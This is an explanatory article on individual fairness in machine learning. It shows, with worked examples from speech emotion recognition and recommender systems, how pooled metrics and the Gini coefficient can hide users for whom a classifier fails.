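# Individual-level fairness in machine learning: how aggregate metrics hide performance gaps between people

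## What is individual fairness, and how does it differ from group fairness?

Individual fairness in machine learning requires an automated system to be fair to each person, not only to each demographic group on average. Researchers use the term in two senses. In one, a system is fair when it gives similar people similar outputs. In the other, it is fair when it works about equally well for everyone who uses it. The two are easy to confuse, but a system can meet either one while failing the other. Both differ from group fairness, which compares averages for groups such as women and men and has been the focus of much of the research since about 2016.

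### Scoring a classifier

A classifier is a function that takes the available facts about a case and outputs a label. The case may be a loan application, with the labels "will repay" and "will default", or a few seconds of recorded speech, with the labels "angry" and "neutral". Developers build the classifier from training examples, which are cases with known labels, and then score it on a test set of labelled cases that they kept out of training. In FAU-AIBO, a collection of German children's speech for research on emotion recognition, the training examples come from pupils at one school and the test set comes from pupils at another. Five human raters provided the labels that are treated as correct, because there is no direct way to check what a child felt.

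The best-known score is accuracy, the share of test cases that receive the correct label. It misleads when one class is rare. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in their textbook chapter *Classification*, give the example of a classifier that predicts no traffic fatality in the next year, whoever the person is. It is nearly always right and has no value for assessing risk. Recall covers one class at a time: it is the share of examples truly in a class that the classifier assigns to that class. Suppose an emotion classifier labels 100 clips, of which 90 are neutral and 10 angry:

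| True emotion | Labelled neutral | Labelled angry | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (90 clips) | 81 | 9 | 81/90 = 0.90 |
| Angry (10 clips) | 6 | 4 | 4/10 = 0.40 |

Accuracy is (81 + 4)/100 = 0.85. A classifier that labelled every clip "neutral" would do better, at 0.90, without ever finding an angry speaker. Unweighted average recall (UAR) removes that advantage. It is the recall for each class, averaged with equal weight per class:

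UAR = (recall for class 1 + … + recall for class K) / K

The classifier in the table has a UAR of (0.90 + 0.40)/2 = 0.65, while the one that labels everything neutral has (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50. With K classes, a classifier that always outputs the same label scores 1/K, so a useful classifier has to score above 0.50 for two emotions and above 0.25 for four.

Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025), in *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, say unweighted average recall (UAR) has been the field's standard metric since its first open competition in 2009. Three of the 43 models in their first round of training scored exactly 0.500 on a task with two classes, 0.250 on one with four and 0.200 on one with five, which is chance level for each task. Those models had learned nothing usable, but plain accuracy could have made them look respectable because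 the classes were so imbalanced.

Both accuracy and UAR normally serve as aggregate metrics: the evaluator computes one score over all test examples pooled together, whoever they came from.

### Group fairness

Group fairness requires that some statistic be equal across groups. Write Y for the true outcome, Ŷ for the classifier's label and A for the group a person belongs to. The simplest version, demographic parity, requires equal acceptance rates:

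Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

If a bank approves 40% of male applicants, it must approve 40% of female applicants.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a bank could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched. This can happen without malice when the bank has little training data on one of the groups. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, even a perfect classifier, one that approves exactly the people who will repay, violates demographic parity.

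Their alternative, equalized odds, compares people who have the same true outcome:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires the bank to approve the same share of women as men, both among applicants who would repay and among those who would default. A perfect classifier always meets both conditions. Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates only among applicants who would repay.

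Equalized odds ties in closely with recall. With two classes, the share of true repayers whom the bank approves is the recall for one class, and the share of true defaulters whom it refuses is the recall for the other. A classifier that satisfies equalized odds therefore has the same UAR in every group. (The converse fails, since a high recall for one class can offset a low recall for the other.)

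*Classification* explains that when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, the most accurate possible classifier will generally have unequal error rates, and forcing these rates to be equal makes the classifier worse for some group than it had to be. It argues that unequal error rates still show whom the mistakes harm, and that reporting them gives developers a reason to collect better data.

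Demographic parity and equalized odds both concern group averages. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because an auditor can check them using only the joint statistics of outcome, label and group, without looking at any applicant's file. They don't restrict how a model treats any one member of a group, as long as the group's averages meet the criterion.

### Similar-treatment fairness

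*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed the best-known definition of individual fairness to address that gap. It describes cases that satisfy demographic parity but are "blatantly unfair" from an individual's point of view. In one, a firm interviews enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but takes less care to invite the strongest of them, who might have competed well for the job. In another, an advertiser reaches equal shares of two groups but picks people likely to want the product in one group and people very unlikely to want it in the other.

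Their remedy is the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, which they state as an inequality. For every pair of people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

On the right, d(x, y) is the distance between the two people for the task at hand, say from 0 (alike) to 1 (entirely different). On the left, M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the classifier gives person x each possible outcome, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. One of the paper's two choices of D is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute differences in probability. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the difference between the two people's approval probabilities. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and the bank approves one with probability 0.70, it must approve the other with a probability between 0.60 and 0.80. Mathematicians call an inequality of this form a Lipschitz condition.

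The condition uses probabilities because a fixed cutoff gives opposite outcomes to some applicants who are almost identical. If a bank sets its cutoff at a credit score of 650, an applicant at 650 is certain to be approved and one at 649 is certain to be refused. To meet the condition, the chance of approval has to rise gradually with the score.

More than one classifier can satisfy the inequality. Giving everybody the same probabilities always satisfies it, because the left side is then zero. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat the inequality as a constraint. Among the classifiers that satisfy it, the company picks the one that best serves its own goals, which can be found with linear programming, a standard optimisation method. Two advertisers could use the same measure of creditworthiness even if one seeks people with good credit and the other seeks people with poor credit.

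Choosing the distance measure d involves nearly all the ethical judgement, and d has to be specific to the task. Two people with equal incomes, debts and repayment records are alike for the purposes of a loan, but they may be far apart for the purposes of a drug dose if their kidneys function differently. Somebody also has to decide whether to correct for disadvantage, as some college admissions offices do when they add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. Dwork and colleagues want the measure to be public and open to revision, and they imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it. They point to credit scores and admissions formulas as rough measures already in use, and suggest asking a panel of experts to rate selected pairs. They concede that justifying access to such a measure is "one of the most challenging aspects" of the framework.

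Similarity remains difficult to measure. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that for a very large population, even writing down an appropriate measure could be infeasible. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, still lists similar predictions for similar individuals as one of the most widely adopted meanings of individual fairness. It also describes a counterfactual variant, which compares each person with a hypothetical copy who differs only in a sensitive characteristic such as sex. This variant avoids the need to judge how similar different people are, but it covers only that one characteristic.

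*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) stresses that similar-treatment fairness has the practical advantage of needing no record of anyone's race or sex, but warns that enforcing it alone may widen disparities between groups. Dwork and colleagues had already shown when this can happen. Their condition guarantees demographic parity between two groups only if the groups are close together under d, so that each member of one has near neighbours in the other. If almost all members of a minority have low credit scores, for example, a lender could show everyone with a low score a deliberately hostile advertisement and drive away nearly all of its minority customers while still treating similar people similarly.

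### Equal-performance fairness

The other sense of individual fairness starts from how well the system works for a person. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller (2024), in *Enrolment-based personalisation for improving individual-level fairness in speech emotion recognition*, note that the usual evaluation counts each clip as an independent trial and ignores who spoke it. They put the speaker first. The evaluator imagines drawing speakers at random and then drawing clips from each speaker, and computes UAR separately on each speaker's clips:

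uᵢ = UAR on the clips of speaker i alone

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025) call uᵢ the speaker's utility, the benefit the speaker can expect from having emotions recognised correctly, and note that this benefit depends on the application. They also allow accuracy or any other metric to replace UAR, so a more general name for uᵢ is per-person performance. The evaluator gets a list u₁, …, u_N instead of a single number and checks how equal its entries are. Perfect equal-performance fairness means that all the entries are the same.

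This definition compares error rates, as equalized odds does, but treats each person as a group of one. It requires no measure of distance between people and no demographic categories. It does require a record of which person each example came from and correct labels, which similar-treatment fairness doesn't need.

| Requirement | What it compares | What an evaluator must have |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Acceptance rates of groups | Outputs, group membership |
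| Equalized odds | Error rates of groups | Outputs, correct labels, group membership |
| Similar-treatment fairness | Outputs for pairs of people | Output probabilities, a task-specific distance |
| Equal-performance fairness | Performance for each person | Outputs, correct labels, identities, many examples per person |

The performance sense is also common outside speech research. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, reports that fairness to users of recommender systems, which suggest items such as films or songs, usually concerns differences in how effective the recommendations are for them. A related idea, maxmin fairness, puts the most disadvantaged individuals first. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adopts it as a form of individual fairness because it does not require defining a distance between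 people.

### How a system can satisfy one and violate the other

A hypothetical call centre uses an emotion classifier to send angry callers straight to a supervisor. Anna and Ben have each made ten angry and ten neutral calls. The classifier labels loud calls "angry" and quiet calls "neutral". We can apply Dwork and colleagues' inequality to calls instead of people, with a distance of 0 between equally loud calls and 1 between all others. The classifier satisfies the inequality because equally loud calls always receive the same label. Anna is loud when angry and quiet when neutral, so her UAR is 1.0. Ben's volume is unrelated to his mood. Five of his angry calls and five of his neutral calls are loud, so his recall is 0.5 for each class and his UAR is 0.5, which is chance level. The classifier therefore has similar-treatment fairness but lacks equal-performance fairness.

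Now suppose that each of Chloe's calls sounds exactly like one of Anna's, and that a different classifier also takes the caller's account number as input. It misses two of Anna's ten angry calls and labels all her neutral ones correctly. It finds all of Chloe's angry calls but mislabels two of her neutral ones. Both women have a UAR of 0.9, so performance is equal. Yet the classifier gives them opposite labels on four pairs of identical calls. In two of those pairs both women are angry, but Anna waits in the queue while Chloe goes straight through.

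In *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) found the same split in the measures that researchers use for recommender systems. Most of these measures, such as the standard deviation of effectiveness across users, don't account for how similar the users are. The one exception, a score called UF, measures whether similar users receive similar items, but not whether those items are relevant. The researchers started with relevant recommendations for every user, then replaced them with wholly irrelevant ones for an additional 10% of users at a time. Inequality should peak when half the users have relevant recommendations and half have irrelevant ones. The standard deviation did peak there, but UF hardly changed. When they kept the recommendations fixed and varied how similar the users were to one another, UF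 changed and the standard deviation stayed constant.

Rampisela and colleagues conclude that each approach is incomplete. A user with very narrow tastes, for whom few items are relevant, may get worse recommendations than a fan of popular films without any unfairness. Two similar users may get the same list, and only one of them may like it. They propose a measure, Pairwise User unFairness, that averages over all pairs of users the quantity

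sim(u, u′) × |S(u) − S(u′)|

where S is the effectiveness of the system for a user and sim, between 0 and 1, is the similarity of the pair. A gap in performance counts in full between identical users and not at all between entirely dissimilar ones.

This repair is only partly convincing. It brings back the similarity measure, and they acknowledge that there is no single ground truth for similarity. It also gives little weight to people who resemble no one else. They simulated mostly dissimilar users, a pattern they also observed in real data from a video service. The standard deviation stayed at about 0.2, while the new measure fell almost to 0, its value for perfect fairness. They take this as a sign that the standard deviation makes a system look less fair than it is. In emotion recognition, it is at least as natural to conclude that the new measure makes the system look fairer than it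 is, because the classifier is likely to fail a speaker whose anger sounds like no one else's, and the new measure would give that failure little weight.

For that reason, and because published speech datasets identify speakers but have no agreed measure of distance between them, "individual fairness" from here on means equal-performance fairness, unless Dwork and colleagues' definition comes up by name. Measuring it requires enough data from each person. A speaker with four angry clips can only have a recall for anger of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so one clip can change the score by 0.25, and recall is undefined for a speaker with no angry clips. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller collected one sample clip of every emotion from each speaker to adapt their system to that speaker's voice, but had to substitute silence wherever a speaker had no clip of an emotion. In the extreme case, a loan applicant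 receives only one decision, so per-person accuracy is either 0 or 1, and an auditor has to compare pairs of similar applicants instead.

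## How can a good average hide users for whom the system fails?

An average can hide poor performance for some people in two ways. It replaces per-person scores with one number, and it may give some people far more weight than others. The invented examples below are small enough to check by hand.

### The same mean with a different spread

Suppose a classifier has ten users. It labels 95% of examples correctly for nine of them and 45% for the tenth, so its average accuracy is (9 × 0.95 + 0.45)/10 = 0.90. If the task has two equally common labels, random guessing would be right 50% of the time, which is better than the tenth user gets. A second classifier is right 90% of the time for all ten users, so its average is also 0.90. An evaluator who sees only the averages has no reason to prefer either classifier.

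The average does limit how many people can be badly served. An average accuracy of 90% means an average error rate of 10%. Anyone with an accuracy of 50% or less has an error rate of at least 50%, so by Markov's inequality at most 0.10/0.50 = 20% of users can be in that position. The limit is reached when two users in ten have 50% accuracy and the other eight have 100%. A product with a million users can therefore average 90% accuracy and still be right half the time or less for 200,000 of them. With an average of 99%, that number can still be as high as 20,000.

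The same problem affects comparisons between two versions of a system. Suppose an update to the second classifier raises accuracy from 90% to 92% for nine users and lowers it to 72% for the tenth. The average stays at 90%, so the update appears to have had no effect. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) cautions about its own results that an average effect of zero can conceal opposite effects on different users. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023), in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, point out that even a statistically significant gain in the average may come with losses for some users, and that the average may not match any user's experience.

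### Heavy users count for more

So far each user has counted equally. An aggregate metric weights people by how many examples they supply. Suppose the nine well-served users supply 200 examples each and the tenth only 20:

| | Examples | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine heavy users together | 1,800 | 1,710 | 95% |
| Tenth user | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| All examples pooled | 1,820 | 1,719 | 94.5% |
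| Mean over the ten people | | | 90% |

The tenth user is 10% of the people but contributed only 20 examples, or 1.1% of the total. If the classifier got all 20 wrong, pooled accuracy would fall only to 94.0%.

Write aᵢ for the accuracy on person i's examples, nᵢ for the number of examples and N for the number of people. Then

pooled accuracy = (n₁a₁ + … + n_N a_N) / (n₁ + … + n_N)

mean over people = (a₁ + … + a_N) / N

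A little algebra shows that the difference between them is

pooled accuracy − mean over people = Cov(n, a) / n̄

where n̄ is the average number of examples per person and Cov(n, a) is the covariance, which is positive when people with more examples tend to have higher accuracy. Here it is 8.1 and n̄ is 182, so the difference is 0.0445. The two averages coincide if everyone supplies the same number of examples, or if the number is uncorrelated with accuracy. If the badly served person is the heaviest user, the pooled figure is the more pessimistic one: with 2,000 examples from the tenth user, it would be 68.7%.

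*StreamProfileBench* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for its test of how well language models track people's changing interests from their social media posts. The expected value of the per-user average doesn't depend on how many predictions each user contributes, whereas the pooled average gives more weight to the most active users. The paper therefore reports the per-user average. But that average includes only users who were active on at least three days. About 40% of users had posted on only one day, so even with equal weighting, the average doesn't reflect how well the models work for them.

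There are reasons to expect the badly served users to be light users. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, note that a personalised recommender is generally expected to be less accurate for someone with a short history. People may also give up on a product that doesn't work for them. If the tenth user leaves, the pooled accuracy and the mean over people both rise to 95%, although the classifier has not improved.

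### Average recall can hide speakers

Unweighted average recall (UAR) gives every class equal weight, but it can still hide failures for individual people. Suppose ten speakers each supply 90 neutral clips and 10 angry ones. The classifier recognises neutral speech equally well for everyone, but it finds every angry clip from eight speakers and none from the other two.

| | Neutral recall | Angry recall | UAR | Accuracy |
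|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight | 81/90 = 0.90 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 0.95 | 91% |
| Each of the two | 81/90 = 0.90 | 0/10 = 0.00 | 0.45 | 81% |
| All clips pooled | 810/900 = 0.90 | 80/100 = 0.80 | 0.85 | 89% |

A pooled UAR of 0.85 looks good when chance is 0.50, but two of the ten speakers have a UAR of only 0.45. For them, labeling every clip "neutral" would score higher. Their 81% accuracy hides this because all the correct predictions are on neutral clips. Computing UAR for each speaker doesn't reveal the problem if the evaluator then averages the results, since (8 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.45)/10 is also 0.85.

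The gap between the pooled and per-speaker figures can also be larger. If the two speakers are rarely angry and have only two angry clips each, pooled recall for anger rises to 80/84 = 0.95 and pooled UAR to 0.93, while their own UAR is still 0.45.

In the worst case, a classifier learns to recognise the speaker instead of the emotion. Suppose Dora is angry in 90 of her 100 clips and Emil in 10 of his, and the rest are neutral. The classifier labels all of Dora's clips "angry" and all of Emil's "neutral". Pooled recall is 90/100 for each class, so pooled UAR is 0.90. But within each speaker, recall is 1 for one class and 0 for the other, so each speaker's UAR is 0.50. The classifier can't tell either speaker's anger from their neutral speech. Pooled and per-speaker UAR also differ in real recordings, though by less. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller report a pooled UAR of 0.567 for their baseline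 model on podcast speech, but a mean over speakers of 0.438.

Metrics based on how a classifier ranks examples have the same weakness. AUROC, a common one, is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one. In *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 1,057 repetitions from ten people to examine classifiers that judge from motion-capture data whether a person has performed a physiotherapy exercise correctly. About nine in ten of the pairs used to calculate the pooled AUROC compared a correct repetition from one person with an incorrect one from another. Such comparisons don't measure how well a classifier can tell a patient which of her own repetitions were wrong.

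To demonstrate the effect, Chen and colleagues added a different constant to each person's scores. This changed the pooled AUROC but not the ranking of each person's own repetitions. Their practical result is weaker evidence. Restricting one type of classifier to the joints relevant to each exercise raised its pooled AUROC by 0.027 and lowered its within-person AUROC by 0.007, but both confidence intervals include zero. Most of the difference between the two changes also came from dropping 31 repetitions that had no counterpart from the same person to compare with. Without them, the pooled gain was only 0.005.

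### When pooling creates a gap

Pooling users can also produce a disparity that doesn't exist for any individual user. Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*. To assess fairness to the providers of recommended items, such as publishers, they asked whether relevant items from two groups of providers get equal exposure. An item is relevant if the user would like it, and its exposure can be measured as the chance that the user sees it.

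Researchers had been measuring the gap in two ways. The per-user gap compares the two groups' relevant items within each user's recommendations and then averages the differences over users. The aggregate gap pools all pairs of a user and a relevant item, and compares the groups once. (By "user", Prost and colleagues mean a single request for recommendations, so one person can count as several users.)

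Suppose a news app has 100 articles and shows ten of them to each reader. Ten articles are relevant to a frequent reader, and a different ten are relevant to a casual reader. The app predicts the frequent reader's tastes well, so each article relevant to that reader has a 60% chance of being shown. The chance is only 20% for each article relevant to the casual reader.

| | Chance of being shown | Relevant national articles | Relevant local articles |
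|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent reader | 60% | 8 | 2 |
| Casual reader | 20% | 2 | 8 |

The per-user gap is zero, but when both readers are pooled, a relevant national article has an average chance of (8 × 60% + 2 × 20%)/10 = 52%, and a relevant local article has an average chance of (2 × 60% + 8 × 20%)/10 = 28%. This aggregate gap of 24 percentage points arises only because local articles appeal mostly to the reader the app serves badly.

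An average can even reverse the gap between groups that each user sees, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. In an example from Prost and colleagues, two users each see one group's items ranked below the other's, yet that group has the better average position overall, 4.3 against 4.7. They compare this with graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men had the higher overall admission rate even though women had a slight advantage within departments. Men had tended to apply to departments that admitted a larger share of their applicants.

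They prove that the aggregate gap combines the per-user gap with two other factors, performance and competition. Performance is how much more exposure the recommender gives to a user's relevant items than to irrelevant ones, and it produces the gap in the news example. Competition occurs when a user's relevant items vie for limited space. If 20 articles are relevant to a reader who sees only ten, even a perfect recommender can show each only half the time on average. A group of publishers whose articles appeal to readers with broad interests will therefore get less exposure per relevant article.

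In 160 simulations that varied both factors, the aggregate gap differed from the true per-user gap by 4.0 percentage points on average. The true per-user gap is hard to compute in a live recommender because there is seldom data on more than one relevant item per request. Prost and colleagues estimated it by reweighting the data until both groups of items had the same mix of users. In the news example, giving each reader half the weight puts both kinds of newspaper at 40%. The method's estimates were off by 0.9 points on average in the simulations. When they applied it to a real recommender, the group with less exposure in aggregate had more exposure among similar users. That result depends on which user characteristics they chose to match, and there is no true value for the real system to check it against.

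Local newspapers in the example do reach fewer of the people who would like their articles, so the 24-point aggregate gap is real. But it arises because the app performs worse for the casual reader than for the other reader, and pooling the two makes this look like unequal treatment of publishers. An evaluator who took the gap as bias against local newspapers might make the app favour them, which would create a gap within each reader's page and do little to improve the casual reader's poor recommendations.

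### Which question each average answers

Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller distinguish two ways of drawing test examples, and each corresponds to one of the two averages. If the evaluator draws each example independently, the pooled metric estimates how often the system is right about the next example. If the evaluator draws people first, the mean over people estimates how well the system will work for the next person.

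Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, write the people-first assumption in a form that covers both averages. Federated learning trains one model across many phones or other devices, each of which keeps its own data. They draw a device c at random from the population, draw examples from that device, and average

ρ_c × (expected loss on device c)

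over devices, where ρ_c is a weight that the developer chooses. Setting every ρ_c to 1 counts all devices equally. Making ρ_c proportional to the amount of data on the device weights them much as pooling does. The weighting is thus an open decision, whereas a developer who simply pools the test set may not notice having made one.

Medical statisticians face the same decision when a trial assigns whole hospitals or villages to a treatment. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, imagine three small hospitals with 10 patients each, where the treatment effect is 5, and three large ones with 100 patients each, where it is 1. The average effect is 1.4 over patients and 3 over hospitals, and both numbers are correct. For a treatment meant to reduce deaths, they recommend the average over patients. For a programme meant to stop doctors from prescribing unnecessary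 antibiotics, the average over doctors may matter too, because the aim is to change each doctor's habits. Pooling the patients in the hospital example gives each person equal weight. In emotion recognition, a speaker corresponds to a hospital and a clip to a patient, so people get equal weight when the scores are averaged within each speaker first and then across speakers.

An evaluator can avoid the conflict by collecting the same number of examples from everyone. Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998) suggest this design for handwriting recognition in *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?*, with 100 characters from each of 100 writers. The overall error rate then equals the mean of the writers' individual error rates. It can still hide a writer whose characters the system almost never reads correctly, so an evaluator interested in individuals also needs a measure of how much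 error rates vary between writers.

Pooled accuracy is the right choice when the total number of errors matters and it doesn't matter who they affect. Suppose the 1,820 examples above are a week's calls to a call centre, and its manager wants to know how many the classifier will send to the wrong desk. The answer is 101, or 5.5%, but the mean over people would lead the manager to expect 182. For pooled accuracy to give the right total, the test set must contain the same mix of callers as the real traffic, and many research datasets don't. If a speech collection holds an hour of one speaker and a minute of another, pooling gives the first speaker about sixty times the weight, even if both would use the product equally often.

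## Which measures show how performance is spread across people?

Once an evaluator has a score for each person, u₁, …, u_N, they can measure how unequal the scores are. Some measures use the distances between people's scores, while others depend mainly on the lowest scores. Different measures can rank two classifiers differently on fairness, so it helps to compute them on the same small example.

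Classifier A, from the previous section, has an accuracy of 0.95 for nine users and 0.45 for the tenth. Classifier B has an accuracy of 0.99 for five users and 0.81 for the other five. Both classifiers have an average accuracy of 0.90 across the ten users.

| Measure | A: nine at 0.95, one at 0.45 | B: five at 0.99, five at 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Standard deviation | 0.15 | 0.09 |
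| Best minus worst | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Minimum | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 10th percentile (lowest of ten) | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Isoelastic value, parameter 1 | 0.882 | 0.895 |
| Isoelastic value, parameter 2 | 0.855 | 0.891 |
| Isoelastic value, parameter 10 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

### Standard deviation and the largest gap

The standard deviation is the typical distance of a person's score from the mean μ:

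σ = √( [(u₁ − μ)² + … + (u_N − μ)²] / N )

Nine of classifier A's users are 0.05 above the mean and one is 0.45 below it. The average squared distance is (9 × 0.0025 + 0.2025)/10 = 0.0225, so the standard deviation is its square root, 0.15. (Many programs divide by N − 1 instead of N, which gives 0.158.) The distances from the mean add up to 0.90 for both classifiers, but the standard deviation is higher for A because squaring makes one large distance count for more than several small ones.

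Squaring the deviations also removes the distinction between scores above and below the mean. If nine users were at 0.45 and one at 0.95, the standard deviation would still be 0.15. The standard deviation can even rise because the system serves somebody unusually well. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller compared a baseline emotion classifier with a version that also receives samples of each speaker's emotional speech. On the five-class task, the standard deviation of per-speaker UAR rose slightly, from 0.132 to 0.137, although the lowest score improved from 0.053 to 0.207. The highest score also rose, from 0.806 to 1.000.

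The largest gap is the best score minus the worst. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues, 2024) uses it to find extreme cases in models that predict people's preferences. Its drawbacks are that it depends on only two people's scores and can grow when the best-served person gains, even if nobody else loses.

### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient comes from the study of income. It is half the average gap between two people, divided by the mean:

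G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ| / (2N²μ)

The double sum runs over all N² ordered pairs, including each person paired with themselves. Classifier A has 100 such pairs. Eighteen of them pair the badly served user with someone else, so the gaps add up to 18 × 0.50 = 9, and G = 9/(2 × 100 × 0.90) = 0.05. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same score. When only one person has a nonzero score, it is (N − 1)/N, which approaches 1 as N grows. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller print the formula without the factor 1/(2N²). That version would give classifier A a coefficient of 10, but the values they report, from 0.073 to 0.242, fit the standard version.

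A low Gini can hide the fact that a classifier fails some users, just as a high average can. Classifiers A and B both have a Gini of 0.05, but A does worse than a coin toss for one user in ten, while B doesn't fail anyone. In income statistics, 0.05 would look like almost perfect equality, since even the most equal rich countries have values of about 0.24.

The effect gets stronger with more users. If a share f of people score a and everyone else scores b, then

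G = f(1 − f)(b − a)/μ

With one user in 100 at 0.45 and the rest at 0.95, the Gini is only 0.005. *IF-City*, a 2022 work on fair city planning, makes a related objection. As *IF-City* (2022) explains, a Gini coefficient gives little indication of whether inequality comes from the high or the low end of the distribution. (It also cannot be split cleanly into inequality between groups and inequality within them.)

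Other measures borrowed from economics can do worse. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) describes the Palma ratio, which divides the total held by the top 10% by the total held by the bottom 40%. Perfect equality gives 0.25. Classifier A has a ratio of 0.95/(0.45 + 3 × 0.95) = 0.29 and classifier B has 0.99/(4 × 0.81) = 0.31. A looks more equal because its bottom 40% includes three users with an accuracy of 0.95.

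### Dividing by the mean

The Gini coefficient divides by the mean, so it improves when everyone's score rises by the same amount. Suppose an earlier version of classifier A had an accuracy of 0.75 for nine users and 0.25 for the tenth, and an update adds 0.20 to every user's accuracy. The Gini falls from 0.064 to 0.05, although the tenth user is still 50 points behind the others. The standard deviation stays at 0.15. Dividing by the mean makes sense for incomes, since a gap of $1,000 matters less among millionaires, but it is less obvious that a 50-point gap in accuracy matters less when the average is higher.

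Dividing by the mean has a larger effect when an evaluator computes the Gini from error rates instead of accuracy. Classifier A's error rates are 0.05 for nine users and 0.55 for the tenth. The gaps between users are the same as for accuracy, but the mean is now 0.10, so the Gini is 0.45 instead of 0.05. Readers can't interpret a Gini value unless the evaluator says whether it describes accuracy or error.

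A Gini coefficient computed on errors rises when the average error falls and the gaps between people stay the same. Gowaikar and colleagues trained a model to predict how funny people find jokes, using ratings from 1,000 people who had each rated all 100 jokes. They computed the Gini on each person's squared prediction error. During training the average error fell and the Gini rose, which they interpret as a trade-off between performance and equality. Part of that trade-off may be an artefact of the formula, but not all of it, because the largest error also grew.

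Their comparison of ways to rescale the ratings before training is harder to interpret. Mehestan scaling gave a Gini of 0.10, compared with 0.14 for simple normalisation, and they count this as an improvement in equality. However, the gap between the best- and worst-served person rose from 0.76 to 2.19, and the average error more than tripled. Mehestan scaling can change the units of the model's errors, which would affect the gap and the average error but not the Gini. Without a common scale, we can't tell how much of the larger gap is real.

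### Equality without quality

A spread of zero can occur at any level of performance. If classifier A were degraded until all ten users had an accuracy of 0.45, its standard deviation and Gini would both drop to 0, but nobody would be better off. Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, gives a less extreme example with four users. One system gives them scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The second system is worse for all four users, but its Gini is lower (0.173 versus 0.182).

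Real models can also have a low Gini coefficient while performing poorly. On podcast speech, Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller tested a version of their classifier that receives one neutral sample from each speaker. It had a lower Gini than the baseline (0.233 against 0.242) and a lower standard deviation (0.170 against 0.200), but its mean score across speakers was also lower (0.361 against 0.438). Gowaikar and colleagues report Ginis of only about 0.01 for a model that predicts which of two street photographs a person will prefer. Its accuracy was about 51%, barely above chance, and a model that has learned almost nothing has little room to perform better for one person than another.

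### The number of classes limits the Gini

Because chance-level UAR is 0.50 with two classes but only 0.20 with five, the number of classes restricts how unequal the scores can be. If everyone scores between the chance level c and 1, the largest possible Gini is

G_max = (1 − √c)/(1 + √c)

which is reached when a share 1/(1 + √c) of the people are at chance and the rest have perfect scores. For two classes the limit is 0.17, for four it is 0.33 and for five it is 0.38. A Gini of 0.15 would be close to the worst possible value on a task with two classes but moderate on one with five. (Individual speakers can score below chance, so real data can exceed these limits.)

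A simple remedy is to subtract the chance level from every score before computing the Gini. That leaves the gaps unchanged and replaces μ in the denominator by μ − c, so the corrected value is

G × μ/(μ − c)

Correcting for chance makes a large difference on FAU-AIBO, a collection of children's speech that researchers use with either two or five emotion classes. The baseline model of Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller has a Gini of 0.091 with two classes and 0.160 with five, so it seems far less fair on the harder task. Its mean UAR over speakers is 0.699 with two classes and 0.406 with five. The corrected Ginis are 0.091 × 0.699/0.199 = 0.32 and 0.160 × 0.406/0.206 = 0.32, so the difference disappears. The correction is approximate because a speaker who never expresses one of the emotions may have a different chance level. Corrected scores can also be negative, and then the Gini is no longer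 limited to values below 1. Still, the correction is enough to show that the uncorrected Ginis cannot be compared.

### Looking only at the lowest scores

The minimum is the most direct way to find a failing user. It is 0.45 for classifier A and 0.81 for classifier B, which none of the averages show. The philosopher John Rawls's difference principle also supports using the minimum. Rawls argued that people who didn't know which position in society they would occupy would choose the arrangement in which the worst position is best. Diaz applies this principle to search engines and recommenders because librarians' codes of ethics call for equal access to information.

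In practice, the minimum often can't separate systems, because each of them fails completely for somebody. Diaz reports that 83% of the entries in a 2021 competition for search systems tied when he scored each one by its worst query. In three collections of recommendation data, all 21 recommenders tied. The minimum is also especially sensitive to sampling noise.

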